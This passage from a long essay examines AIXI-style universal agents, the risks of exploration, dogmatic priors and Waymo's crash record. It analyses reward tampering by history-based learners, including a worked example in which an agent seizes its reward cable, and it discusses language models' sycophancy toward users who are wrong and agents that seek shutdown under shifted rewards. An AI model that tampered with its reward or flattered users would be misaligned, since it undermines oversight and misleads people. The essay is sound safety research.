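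Researchers in continual learning, who study agents that never stop learning, draw a different lesson from limited computation, which is that the world is bigger than any agent in it. Javed and Sutton proposed this "big world hypothesis" in 2024. To model it, earlier work put explicit limits on the agent, while *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes the agent a process that the environment simulates, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. In universal AI, by contrast, both the environment and AIXI are unbounded.

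In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. This criticism applies well to asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's shortfall to vanish. A small agent in a big world may do better if it never settles on one solution. For example, a delivery robot that can remember 100 streets might work in a city with 10,000, spending a month in each district. It should learn the streets around it, forget them when it moves on, and learn them again if it returns. Abel and colleagues also think the field focuses too much on modelling environments and too little on modelling agents, a criticism that applies to both sides of the dispute about finite-state models.

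Forgetting is dangerous where mistakes can be permanent. An agent that has learnt from 340 presses to leave a switch alone may forget the result and have to test the switch again, at the same risk as before. An agent with a fixed amount of memory also can't make its tests ever rarer, because it can't keep track of ever longer intervals. Eventually it either stops pressing the switch for good or goes on pressing it at some steady average rate. If it goes on, the car's chance of survival falls exponentially over time, much faster than on the $1/t$ schedule.

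If an agent is too small to represent its world, all its models may be wrong. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a theory from economics to study what such an agent learns. Let $Q(y \mid a)$ be the true probability of consequence $y$ after action $a$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid a)$ the probability that the agent's model $\theta$ gives. If the agent takes actions with probabilities $\pi(a)$, its beliefs settle on the models that best fit the resulting data:

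$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures information gain. Each action has weight $\pi(a)$, so the agent's behaviour affects which wrong model looks best, and that model may in turn justify the behaviour.

Another version of the toy car shows how this can happen. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps, and in all the driver's models the risk of a wreck is the same at any speed. In fact, driving fast has a 1 per cent risk per step and driving slowly has none. A driver who always goes fast spends about half the time waiting for repairs and averages 0.5 per step. In the best-fitting model, the risk is 1 per cent at both speeds, so driving slowly would average only 0.4. The driver therefore keeps driving fast, although driving slowly would earn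 0.8. More data won't correct the mistake, because speed doesn't affect the risk in any of the models.

Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why language models keep agreeing with users who are wrong, arguing that the models can't distinguish approval from accuracy. They report that experiments on six model families match their predictions. Their theory assumes a learner that updates its beliefs from the consequences of its actions in an unchanging environment, which is at best a rough description of a language model. But the theory of AIXI rules out the driver's mistake by assumption, since AIXI's candidates include the true environment. AIXI Labs lists learning in "unrealizable" environments, those missing from the learner's candidates, among its research interests.

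### Reward as a signal

The commenter who doubted the forecast in AIXI Labs' July 2026 announcement argued that developers use rewards to signal the behaviour they want, whereas history-based learners such as AIXI maximise the rewards themselves. In the commenter's view, the difference hardly matters when an agent plays a computer game and is too weak to cheat, but it matters in more complex situations. The commenter cites *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, and reads it as concluding that, under a few conditions, history-based learners end up tampering with their reward however people assign it.

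A simple example shows why an agent might tamper with its reward. A supervisor types in scores, which reach the agent through a cable, and honest work earns 0.8 per step. The agent considers two hypotheses: that its reward is the score the supervisor means to give, and that its reward is whatever arrives through the cable. The two have always agreed, so the agent can't tell them apart from experience. Suppose tampering with the cable gives a reward of 1 per step forever if the second hypothesis is true, and loses one step's reward if the first is true. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that maximises expected reward tampers if it gives the second hypothesis more than about 4 per cent weight.

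The commenter doesn't dispute that such learners would tamper, but finds it unsurprising because the problem they solve doesn't require the reward to communicate what anyone wants. The commenter thinks advanced AI is better described by an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's wishes but only the person knows what they are. The machine treats what the person does, including any rewards they give, as evidence about those wishes, so it would have no reason to interfere with the cable and destroy that evidence. A comment under *responses to all criticisms of aixi* similarly argues that an AI should care about the future only through what humans want, whereas AIXI cares about it directly.

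The commenter also thinks current training methods partly solve the problem of communicating what people want. Short episodes make it easier to judge what deserves a reward, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how a system will generalise. Developers therefore have a reason to keep these methods, and would move to broader tasks only if they could still communicate what they want.

Researchers who study history-based learners have worked on this problem. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) classifies the ways such agents can become misaligned, including reward tampering and badly specified rewards, and suggests a remedy for each type. However, this work doesn't show that AIXI is the right starting point.

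A stronger reply is that a system doesn't treat reward as evidence just because its developers intend it to. Michael Cohen, in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that it matters how "natural" it is for a system to learn to do what its supervisor hopes rather than whatever maximises reward. Describing the situation as an assistance game doesn't settle this, because developers still have to train the system to play that game, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores, even if the supervisor would disapprove of how the system earned them.

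The objection is most convincing for present systems. AIXI Labs' forecast concerns agents that learn continually over long periods, and Genewein and colleagues say that current models still do this badly and that researchers are working on it. The commenter accepts that short episodes may not be the final form of AI, and suggests that the forecast would be more convincing if someone described a series of agents that begins with ones like today's and gets steadily better at assistance games, until one of them stops responding to what people want. None of the replies under the announcement provided such a series.

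### Do neural networks approximate universal prediction?

To converge towards AIXI, trained systems would also have to predict roughly as it does. In the same discussion, someone replying for AIXI Labs wrote that "the best known AIXI approximation is LLMs" (large language models).

Grau-Moya and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can learn to approximate Solomonoff's method of prediction if it trains on the output of random programs. The mathematics of training explains why this should work. Training minimises the average log loss, and if the training sequences $x$ come from a distribution $P$, the average loss of a predictor $q$ is

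$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[-\log_2 q(x)\right] = \mathrm{Ent}(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(P)$ is the entropy of the data. The loss is lowest when $q = P$. If random programs with a time limit produce the data, training therefore pushes the network towards a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture. Language models train mainly on human text, so the same formula implies that training pushes them towards the distribution of that text.

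Any closer resemblance to universal prediction in ordinary networks would have to come from the networks themselves or from how they learn. Ebtekar and colleagues survey the evidence for this and call it preliminary. They point out that histograms can also represent any function, so this ability doesn't explain why networks generalise well. A result by Arthur Jacot is more relevant. Under certain assumptions, it closely relates a measure of a network's parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It isn't yet clear whether practical training methods keep that measure small.

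Ebtekar and colleagues also cite arguments that the way language models learn from examples in a prompt resembles Bayesian inference. They add that the networks trained on random programs did well on inputs they hadn't seen. The training data alone can't explain this, because a network could fit that data perfectly and still behave arbitrarily on new inputs. The architecture or the training method must already have favored the right answers.

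Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the comparison with Solomonoff's method in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that minimising log loss fits a network to whatever probabilities are in its data and does not by itself favour shorter programs. This is compatible with the 2024 experiment, where the preference for simplicity came from the random programs. Zenil and colleagues also accept that a language model may learn algorithms internally.

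One study tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences from a class of 177,591 programs. It compared each model with a simple code that predicts the next symbol from how often each symbol has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 10 per cent can never fall more than $\log_2(1/0.10) \approx 3.32$ bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

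Exceeding the 3.32-bit limit proves little, because a universal mixture might give the simple code a much smaller weight. A weight of about 1 in 8,000, for example, would allow a gap of 13 bits. Whether the gap stops growing is more informative. Over 256 symbols, the gaps for the three models nearest the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while the gaps for others kept growing. Those other models did not behave like a mixture that gives the simple code any reasonable weight, though their gaps could level off after more symbols.

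The format of the test may explain some of the shortfall, since strings of digits in the text that models are trained on tend to end or turn into words. The results also don't cover the strongest systems. Zenil and colleagues consider the frontier systems Fable and Astra better, though still limited, candidates for higher forms of induction, because they combine neural networks with the explicit construction of models.

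Networks can approximate universal prediction when researchers train them to do so, and ordinary training may favour simple functions. But this evidence does not yet show that language models closely approximate Solomonoff's method. Even if they did, predicting well would not make them maximise long-run reward the way AIXI does.

### Which objections affect the stress test

All these objections weaken the general setting as a forecast of how advanced systems will behave. They matter less when the setting is used as a stress test, to find out whether a proposed safety method fails. A failure in theory is a useful warning if real agents could fail in the same way. The agent that presses the switch with probability $1/t$ is computable, has no universal prior and faces no other agents, yet it still wrecks its car. The warning about exploration therefore holds despite the objections about embeddedness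 and limited computation and the doubts about language models.

If a system treats reward as evidence of what people want, theorems about agents that maximise reward are a poor reason to expect it to tamper with that reward. But this objection doesn't remove the problem of the switch. Suppose the system's designers guarantee that it will eventually serve a person's wishes nearly as well as possible in every computable environment. In some of those environments, the next press of the switch gives the person everything they want from then on, so the system has to keep pressing to meet the guarantee, however well it understands what the person wants.

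Proofs of safety are more vulnerable than warnings, because every assumption in them has to hold for the real agent. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for example, avoids unprecedented events because its models include both the true environment and a copy that punishes the event. The proof doesn't apply if the true environment is missing from those models, if the agent damages its own computer, or if it runs out of time before it finishes comparing its models. An engineer who relied on such a proof would still have to test the agent for mistakes like that of the driver who considers only models in which speed has no effect on the risk of a wreck.

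## Whether giving every environment some weight forces an agent to explore

Cohen and colleagues' theorem about fatal exploration covers only asymptotically optimal agents, but they wrote that their results apply to any agent that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. AIXI seems to fit that description, because it gives every computable environment a positive weight. However, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not cover it.

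Cohen and colleagues cite Orseau's result in the same paper. They add that AIXI may decide at some point that more exploration is not worth the risk, and that given their theorem, "this seems like reasonable behavior". Their sentence about agents that cannot exclude any environment is therefore too broad, since it is true of an agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment but not of one that only gives each environment some weight.

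### A few tries, then none

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of one half. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown step $i$, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent gives a weight of one half to the environment $\nu_\infty$, in which action 1 never pays, and spreads the other half over all the possible starting steps:

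$$w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, there is a one in four chance that action 1 already pays. If the agent tries it once, and goes back to action 0 for good if it fails, it can expect

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875 .$$

Never trying action 1 is worth only 0.5, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the weight of $\nu_\infty$ rises to 102/103. In $\nu_\infty$, another try forfeits one step's reward, which lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.45. Even if the try were certain to succeed in all the other remaining environments, its value would be at most

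$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455 ,$$

so the agent never tries action 1 again. The same calculation works for a failure at any other step.

| Step of the latest failure | Remaining chance that action 1 ever pays | Most that another try can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 0.542 |
| 8 | 9.1% | 0.500 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 0.474 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.455 |

A single failure at step 9 or later ends the agent's exploration. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is step 99, so a more patient agent may explore for longer before it stops.

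Suppose action 1 does start giving reward at step 1,000. The agent assigns this environment a weight of about one in two million and never excludes it. But the agent tries action 1 for the last time well before step 1,000, so its value stays at 0.5 forever, while the optimal value is 1. An asymptotically optimal agent would find the reward, because it could never stop trying action 1.

The agent stops trying even though nothing in this example is dangerous, because each try reduces its reward by half a unit and the chance of success has become too small to justify that loss. If a failed try could also destroy the agent, it would have even less reason to continue.

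### Priors that forbid experiments

An agent whose prior determines when it stops exploring can also stop too early. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct, for any computable policy, a universal prior under which AIXI never departs from that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above some small number $\varepsilon$. They call this a dogmatic prior.

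The construction starts from any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$. It adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves just as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever after. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight, because $\xi$ does. $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains 99 per cent sure that any departure from $\pi$ would leave it with no future reward. A departure is worth less than 0.01, so the agent prefers to keep following $\pi$ even if the value of $\pi$ is only 0.02.

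In the toy car example, suppose $\pi$ is "always drive slowly". AIXI then drives slowly forever, even if it would get a new car after every wreck. If $\pi$ is "always drive fast", AIXI drives fast until it has a wreck, even if the wreck is permanent. So a dogmatic prior can make AIXI either reckless or timid. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* makes the more general point that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

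Leike and Hutter's AIXI can also get stuck in harmless tasks. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can get stuck on a policy that is right only a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on any slot machine that pays anything at all.

For prediction, the choice of universal computer matters little in the long run, because enough data will outweigh it. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for AIXI, because an agent with a dogmatic prior never collects the data that would correct it. The computer behind such a prior doesn't have to be very strange. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the original computer. The number of extra bits the original computer needs to run programs written for the new one depends mainly on how long it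 takes to describe the original computer and $\pi$, and "always drive slowly" has a short description. Requiring short translations between computers would therefore not rule out dogmatic priors for simple policies. As Leike and Hutter note, it would also leave open which computer to start from.

A Bayesian agent does explore enough, whatever positive weights it starts with, if every environment in the class is an ergodic MDP and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. The Bayes-optimal policy is then strongly asymptotically optimal. In these environments no action causes a permanent loss, and any temporary loss eventually becomes small compared with the growing horizon. If the class also includes environments with permanent punishments, a prior can give them enough weight that the agent never experiments.

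Dogmatic priors also weaken the idea of AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence. An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on how the environments are weighted, and AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if it uses the same prior as the measure. Suppose the measure gives 99 per cent of the weight to an environment where AIXI's usual first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The original AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while the best policy scores at least 0.99. Under some other weightings, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

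### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it uses. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the standard doesn't favor AIXI over any other policy there.

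Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and 0 forever otherwise. In that environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

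Even a driver who steers into a wall at the first opportunity is Pareto optimal, because hitting that wall leads to permanent maximal reward in some computable environment. Leike and Hutter's proof requires only environments with finitely many hidden states, so restricting the class to those environments wouldn't make Pareto optimality a more useful standard.

Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on similar environments, which match ordinary experience until the agent takes some action and then reward the agent forever for taking it. A sensible prior can give the absurd ones too little weight to affect what AIXI does, but under a dogmatic prior, one of them can determine its actions.

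After reviewing the known standards, Leike and Hutter concluded that no optimality result for AIXI was both nontrivial and independent of the prior. Weak asymptotic optimality was the only standard they still considered both attainable and nontrivial, and they had doubts about it too. To meet it, they wrote, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be "extremely costly or dangerous". They had identified the difficulty five years before Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Asymptotic optimality removes the dependence on the prior but requires dangerous exploration, which an agent that follows its prior can avoid only if the prior is good.

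### What AIXI expects about its own death

AIXI's experience also gives it a one-sided picture of danger, because it only ever observes its own survival. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this using the probability that goes missing when a program may stop producing output, which they interpret as the agent's chance of dying at that step:

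$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{o_t,\, r_t} \nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) .$$

An agent that maximises expected reward provably behaves exactly as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever. It can therefore take death into account without an explicit concept of it.

Whether the agent avoids or seeks death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. If living brings rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, life brings rewards between −1 and 0, but death still counts as 0. Driving slowly would then give −0.2 per step instead of 0.8, so a driver who knew of an action that led to certain death would take it immediately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues suggest that this effect could serve as a tripwire that makes an agent shut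 itself down when it becomes dangerously intelligent.

They also show that AIXI grows more confident of survival whatever the true risk. For each risky environment, there is a safe one that makes the same predictions about what the agent will see if it survives. Each step the agent survives shifts weight from the risky environment to the safe one. Suppose the two start with equal weights and the risky one has a 1 per cent chance of death per step. The risky environment's share falls to about 27 per cent after 100 steps and about 0.7 per cent after 500.

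This updating is correct, since surviving 500 steps would be unlikely if the risk were real. But suppose that 1,000 such agents all do face the 1 per cent risk. About seven are still running after 500 steps, and each is more than 99 per cent sure that it is safe. The loss of the other 993 doesn't affect the survivors' estimates unless somebody tells them about it.

AIXI becomes more confident that it will survive only under the actions it takes. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it never takes. Martin and colleagues write that it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Similarly, an agent with a dogmatic prior expects untried actions to be harmful as strongly as it did at the start.

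Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability means death, and they work out what follows from treating it as ignorance. The agent then has a range of probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing probability to the possible continuations differently. Wyeth and Hutter define the value of a policy as its lowest expected value over this range, which is known as a Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the value is the same as if the agent had died.

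If a reward of 0 is not possible, the two interpretations can lead to different decisions. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, the risky action pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction first. If the missing probability means death, the safe action, worth 1, is the better choice. If it means ignorance and every reward must be either 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step. Always taking the risky action is then worth

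$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left(1 + 2^{-t}\right) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3} ,$$

so the agent prefers the action it previously avoided. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Whether a universal agent takes such a risk thus depends on how its designers interpret the missing probability, as well as on the prior weights.

### Simplicity relative to what the learner knows

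If so much depends on the prior, designers need a reason to choose one prior over another. Past success alone can't justify that choice, by the No Free Lunch argument. Ebtekar and colleagues instead measure simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. They call this information, together with the computer that can look things up in it, the learner's information vantage point.

Let $q$ be a long string that contains everything the learner can look up. The learner's prior, $M^q(x)$, is the probability that the computer prints a sequence beginning with $x$ if it runs a program of random bits and can consult $q$. Short programs are the likeliest to come up at random, so the prior favours data that a short program could produce with the help of $q$. With the loss $L$ on the data $x$ measured in bits, as before, their limit on the lead of any rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$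 is

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\leq\; \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c ,$$

where $M^{p,q}$ is the same prior for a learner that can also consult $p$, and $c$ depends only on the choice of computer. The logarithm on the right measures how many bits of information the rival's code contains about the data, beyond what $q$ already provides.

For example, suppose the data are the results of 100 fair coin tosses. A rival whose code already contains the results can be 100 bits ahead. If $q$ contains them too, and a short program can find them there, the rival has almost no lead. An older bound depended on the length of the rival's code, so it allowed an enormous lead to a rival whose code contained a million random numbers. The new bound allows that rival almost no lead, because those numbers contain no information about the tosses. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program can't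 reliably create such information, even if it uses randomness. A rival with a big lead must therefore have had access to relevant facts that the learner lacked.

This is a good defence of a method of prediction, but the dogmatic prior shows why it doesn't carry over to action. While the agent follows $\pi$, the dogmatic mixture gives every history $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ times the probability that the original mixture gives it. The dogmatic mixture's total loss is therefore less than 1 bit higher than the original's, however long the agent runs. The two priors are almost equally good by this measure, yet one may lead the agent to explore while the other keeps it from trying anything new. The loss counts only predictions about what actually happened, and the priors differ about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

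A fatal mistake also adds very little loss on this scale, even though an agent can make only one. An agent that gives a crash a probability of 1 per cent, and then crashes, loses about 6.6 bits. A predictor could make 150 such mistakes and still be within 1,000 bits of its rival.

AIXI has the same kind of limited guarantee. Its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may remain wrong forever. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the agent perfectly predicts that action 0 will give a reward of one half, but it never learns that action 1 has started to give a reward of 1.

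### Whether pretraining justifies ruling things out

Today's AI systems don't begin with a blank prior. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that, for a pretrained model, $q$ may include the training data or the model's weights, which represent those data. A model trained on text about gravity and falls would assign a very low probability to being able to fly by jumping from high enough. The question is whether this is a good reason to exclude that possibility.

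Training data don't need to rule out an environment completely to stop an agent that maximises expected reward from exploring. In the example of the unlabelled switch, such an agent presses the switch only if it assigns more than about a 4 per cent chance to permanent maximal reward. If the training data bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the agent leaves the switch alone, just as it would if the chance were zero. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment can't rely on its training data in this way, because the data are misleading in some of those environments.

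Training data can also correct the one-sided picture an agent gets from observing only its own survival. Its history can't include its own death, but accident reports describe the deaths of others, and the agent couldn't learn these facts by reasoning alone. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar distinction about a learner in 1960. With unlimited computing power, it might have discovered the design of modern neural networks, but it could not have worked out what later telescopes would show.

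A learner can't be sure that its predictions are accurate, but it can justify them by comparison, because the theorem guarantees that no realistic alternative would have predicted substantially better. The ideal learner also doesn't have to treat everything in $q$ as true. For example, it can consult a manual and still learn from experience that the manual is wrong. A trained network may be less flexible, and it is still unclear how closely such networks approximate universal prediction.

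The justification is strongest for actions that others have already tried and described. Reports that a mushroom has poisoned many people, for example, concern almost the same action that the agent is considering. For an action that nobody has taken, a learner can only draw analogies from the records, and two learners with the same records may draw different ones. The constant $c$ in the theorem allows such differences, and in the toy car example a difference of one bit between two programs changed the decision. If the agent then declines to act, it gets no evidence about whether it was right.

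Designers can decide in advance what an agent should do when the records don't cover a situation. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* relies on its mentors and is cautious because it might receive a reward of $-L$. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a variant that keeps the modelled rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns $-L$ whenever a model stops making predictions. This variant deliberately makes the agent cautious about the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death.

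## Whether driving hazards fade with progress while those of general agents remain

When Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that self-driving car crashes might go away as AI advances, there was little evidence either way. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year, and its cars drove only about 74,000 miles there without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without one across five US metropolitan areas. The claim about self-driving cars can now be checked against a long record of real driving, but no similar record exists for general software agents.

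### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

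The first row rests on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the US government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

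These crash rates are low, but the 2020 forecast was about falling rates. Waymo pools the crashes of all its software versions because separate figures would contain too few crashes to compare. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that Waymo's researchers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over the first 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82 per cent. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but those rates correspond to roughly 16 and 47 crashes, so the fall could be due to chance. Teoh and colleagues conclude that the company is maintaining its level of safety as it expands. That is an achievement, because expansion brings new streets and situations, but crashes still happen.

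Better software may not be able to remove many of the crashes that remain. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and in Teoh and colleagues' sample the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of the 15 that involved two vehicles. They judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of all 64 crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the latest figures, Waymo's cars had 15 such collisions with injuries, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had.

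### Why the record cannot yet settle deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about 1.1 in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove during the study. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

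Over 271.3 million miles, the expected figure for human drivers rises to about six. Waymo's would have to be one or zero for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles for such a test, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, the safety engineer Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. The fleet has since grown so much that the wait should be far shorter, but his objection to early claims about lives saved was sound.

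A count of fatal crashes would also include some that no driver in the robotaxi's place could have prevented. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that in August 2026 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo.

### Who supplies the numbers, and who the cars are compared with

Waymo supplies much of the evidence, including that in the IIHS study. It reports its own mileage voluntarily and writes the descriptions of its crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such descriptions from all operators and compared the results with other fields in the federal records. In 20 of 112 crashes where an airbag deployed, the description didn't mention the airbag and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues avoided that particular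 error by using the separate airbag field.

Researchers have even more choice in how they calculate the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes that the police recorded, over a wider area that includes Oakland. The two methods also count Waymo's own crashes differently. Overall, they still give almost the same reduction in injuries, 82 per cent by Waymo's method and 81 per cent by the other.

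About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside to injure. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. But they can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

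Some critics think the comparison sets too low a standard, since the average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Sober, attentive drivers would be a better benchmark, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. Insurance data allow a partial test. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so the somewhat higher bar made little difference.

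We can't assume that any of this holds for other companies. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), they don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's figures come only from city roads that it has mapped in advance.

### The fleet as the learner

A crash is irreversible, and traffic is not a finite-state system. People change their behaviour, drivers hide their intentions, and no situation recurs exactly. Waymo's safety record is evidence that these facts alone do not make a hazard permanent.

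One reason for the record is that people had been crashing cars for more than a century before a computer drove one, so engineers could write down most of what might go wrong before their cars encountered it. Kusano and colleagues, for example, took their 11 types of crash from existing databases of human crashes. Engineers can also replay past crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

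In driving, the learner is also separate from what a mistake destroys. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the agent that tries an action may not survive it. In a fleet, the learner is the software that all the cars share, together with the engineers who revise it. A crash can destroy a car and kill someone, but the recording survives, and the learner can use it to change how every other car drives. For the learner, this resembles the toy model in which someone replaces a wrecked car, although an injured passenger may be harmed permanently.

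A fleet also gathers experience much faster than any human driver. Waymo's cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once every 10 million miles would come up about every two and a half weeks. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every thousand years.

However, fleets also face traps, because one crash can shut down a whole programme. Even if the software survives, it then has no cars to learn from. Teoh and colleagues give two examples. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

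Cars that share software also share its faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now reviewing whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after the month in which Waymo said it had fixed every affected car. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. If that reflects how the cars now drive, the fleet learned to stop, but it needed more than one update to learn a simple, well-known rule.

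Human help did not always prevent the error either. In one of the Austin incidents, in January 2026, a stopped Waymo sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan. The worker answered "No", and the car then passed a school bus whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating.

### If rare situations never run out

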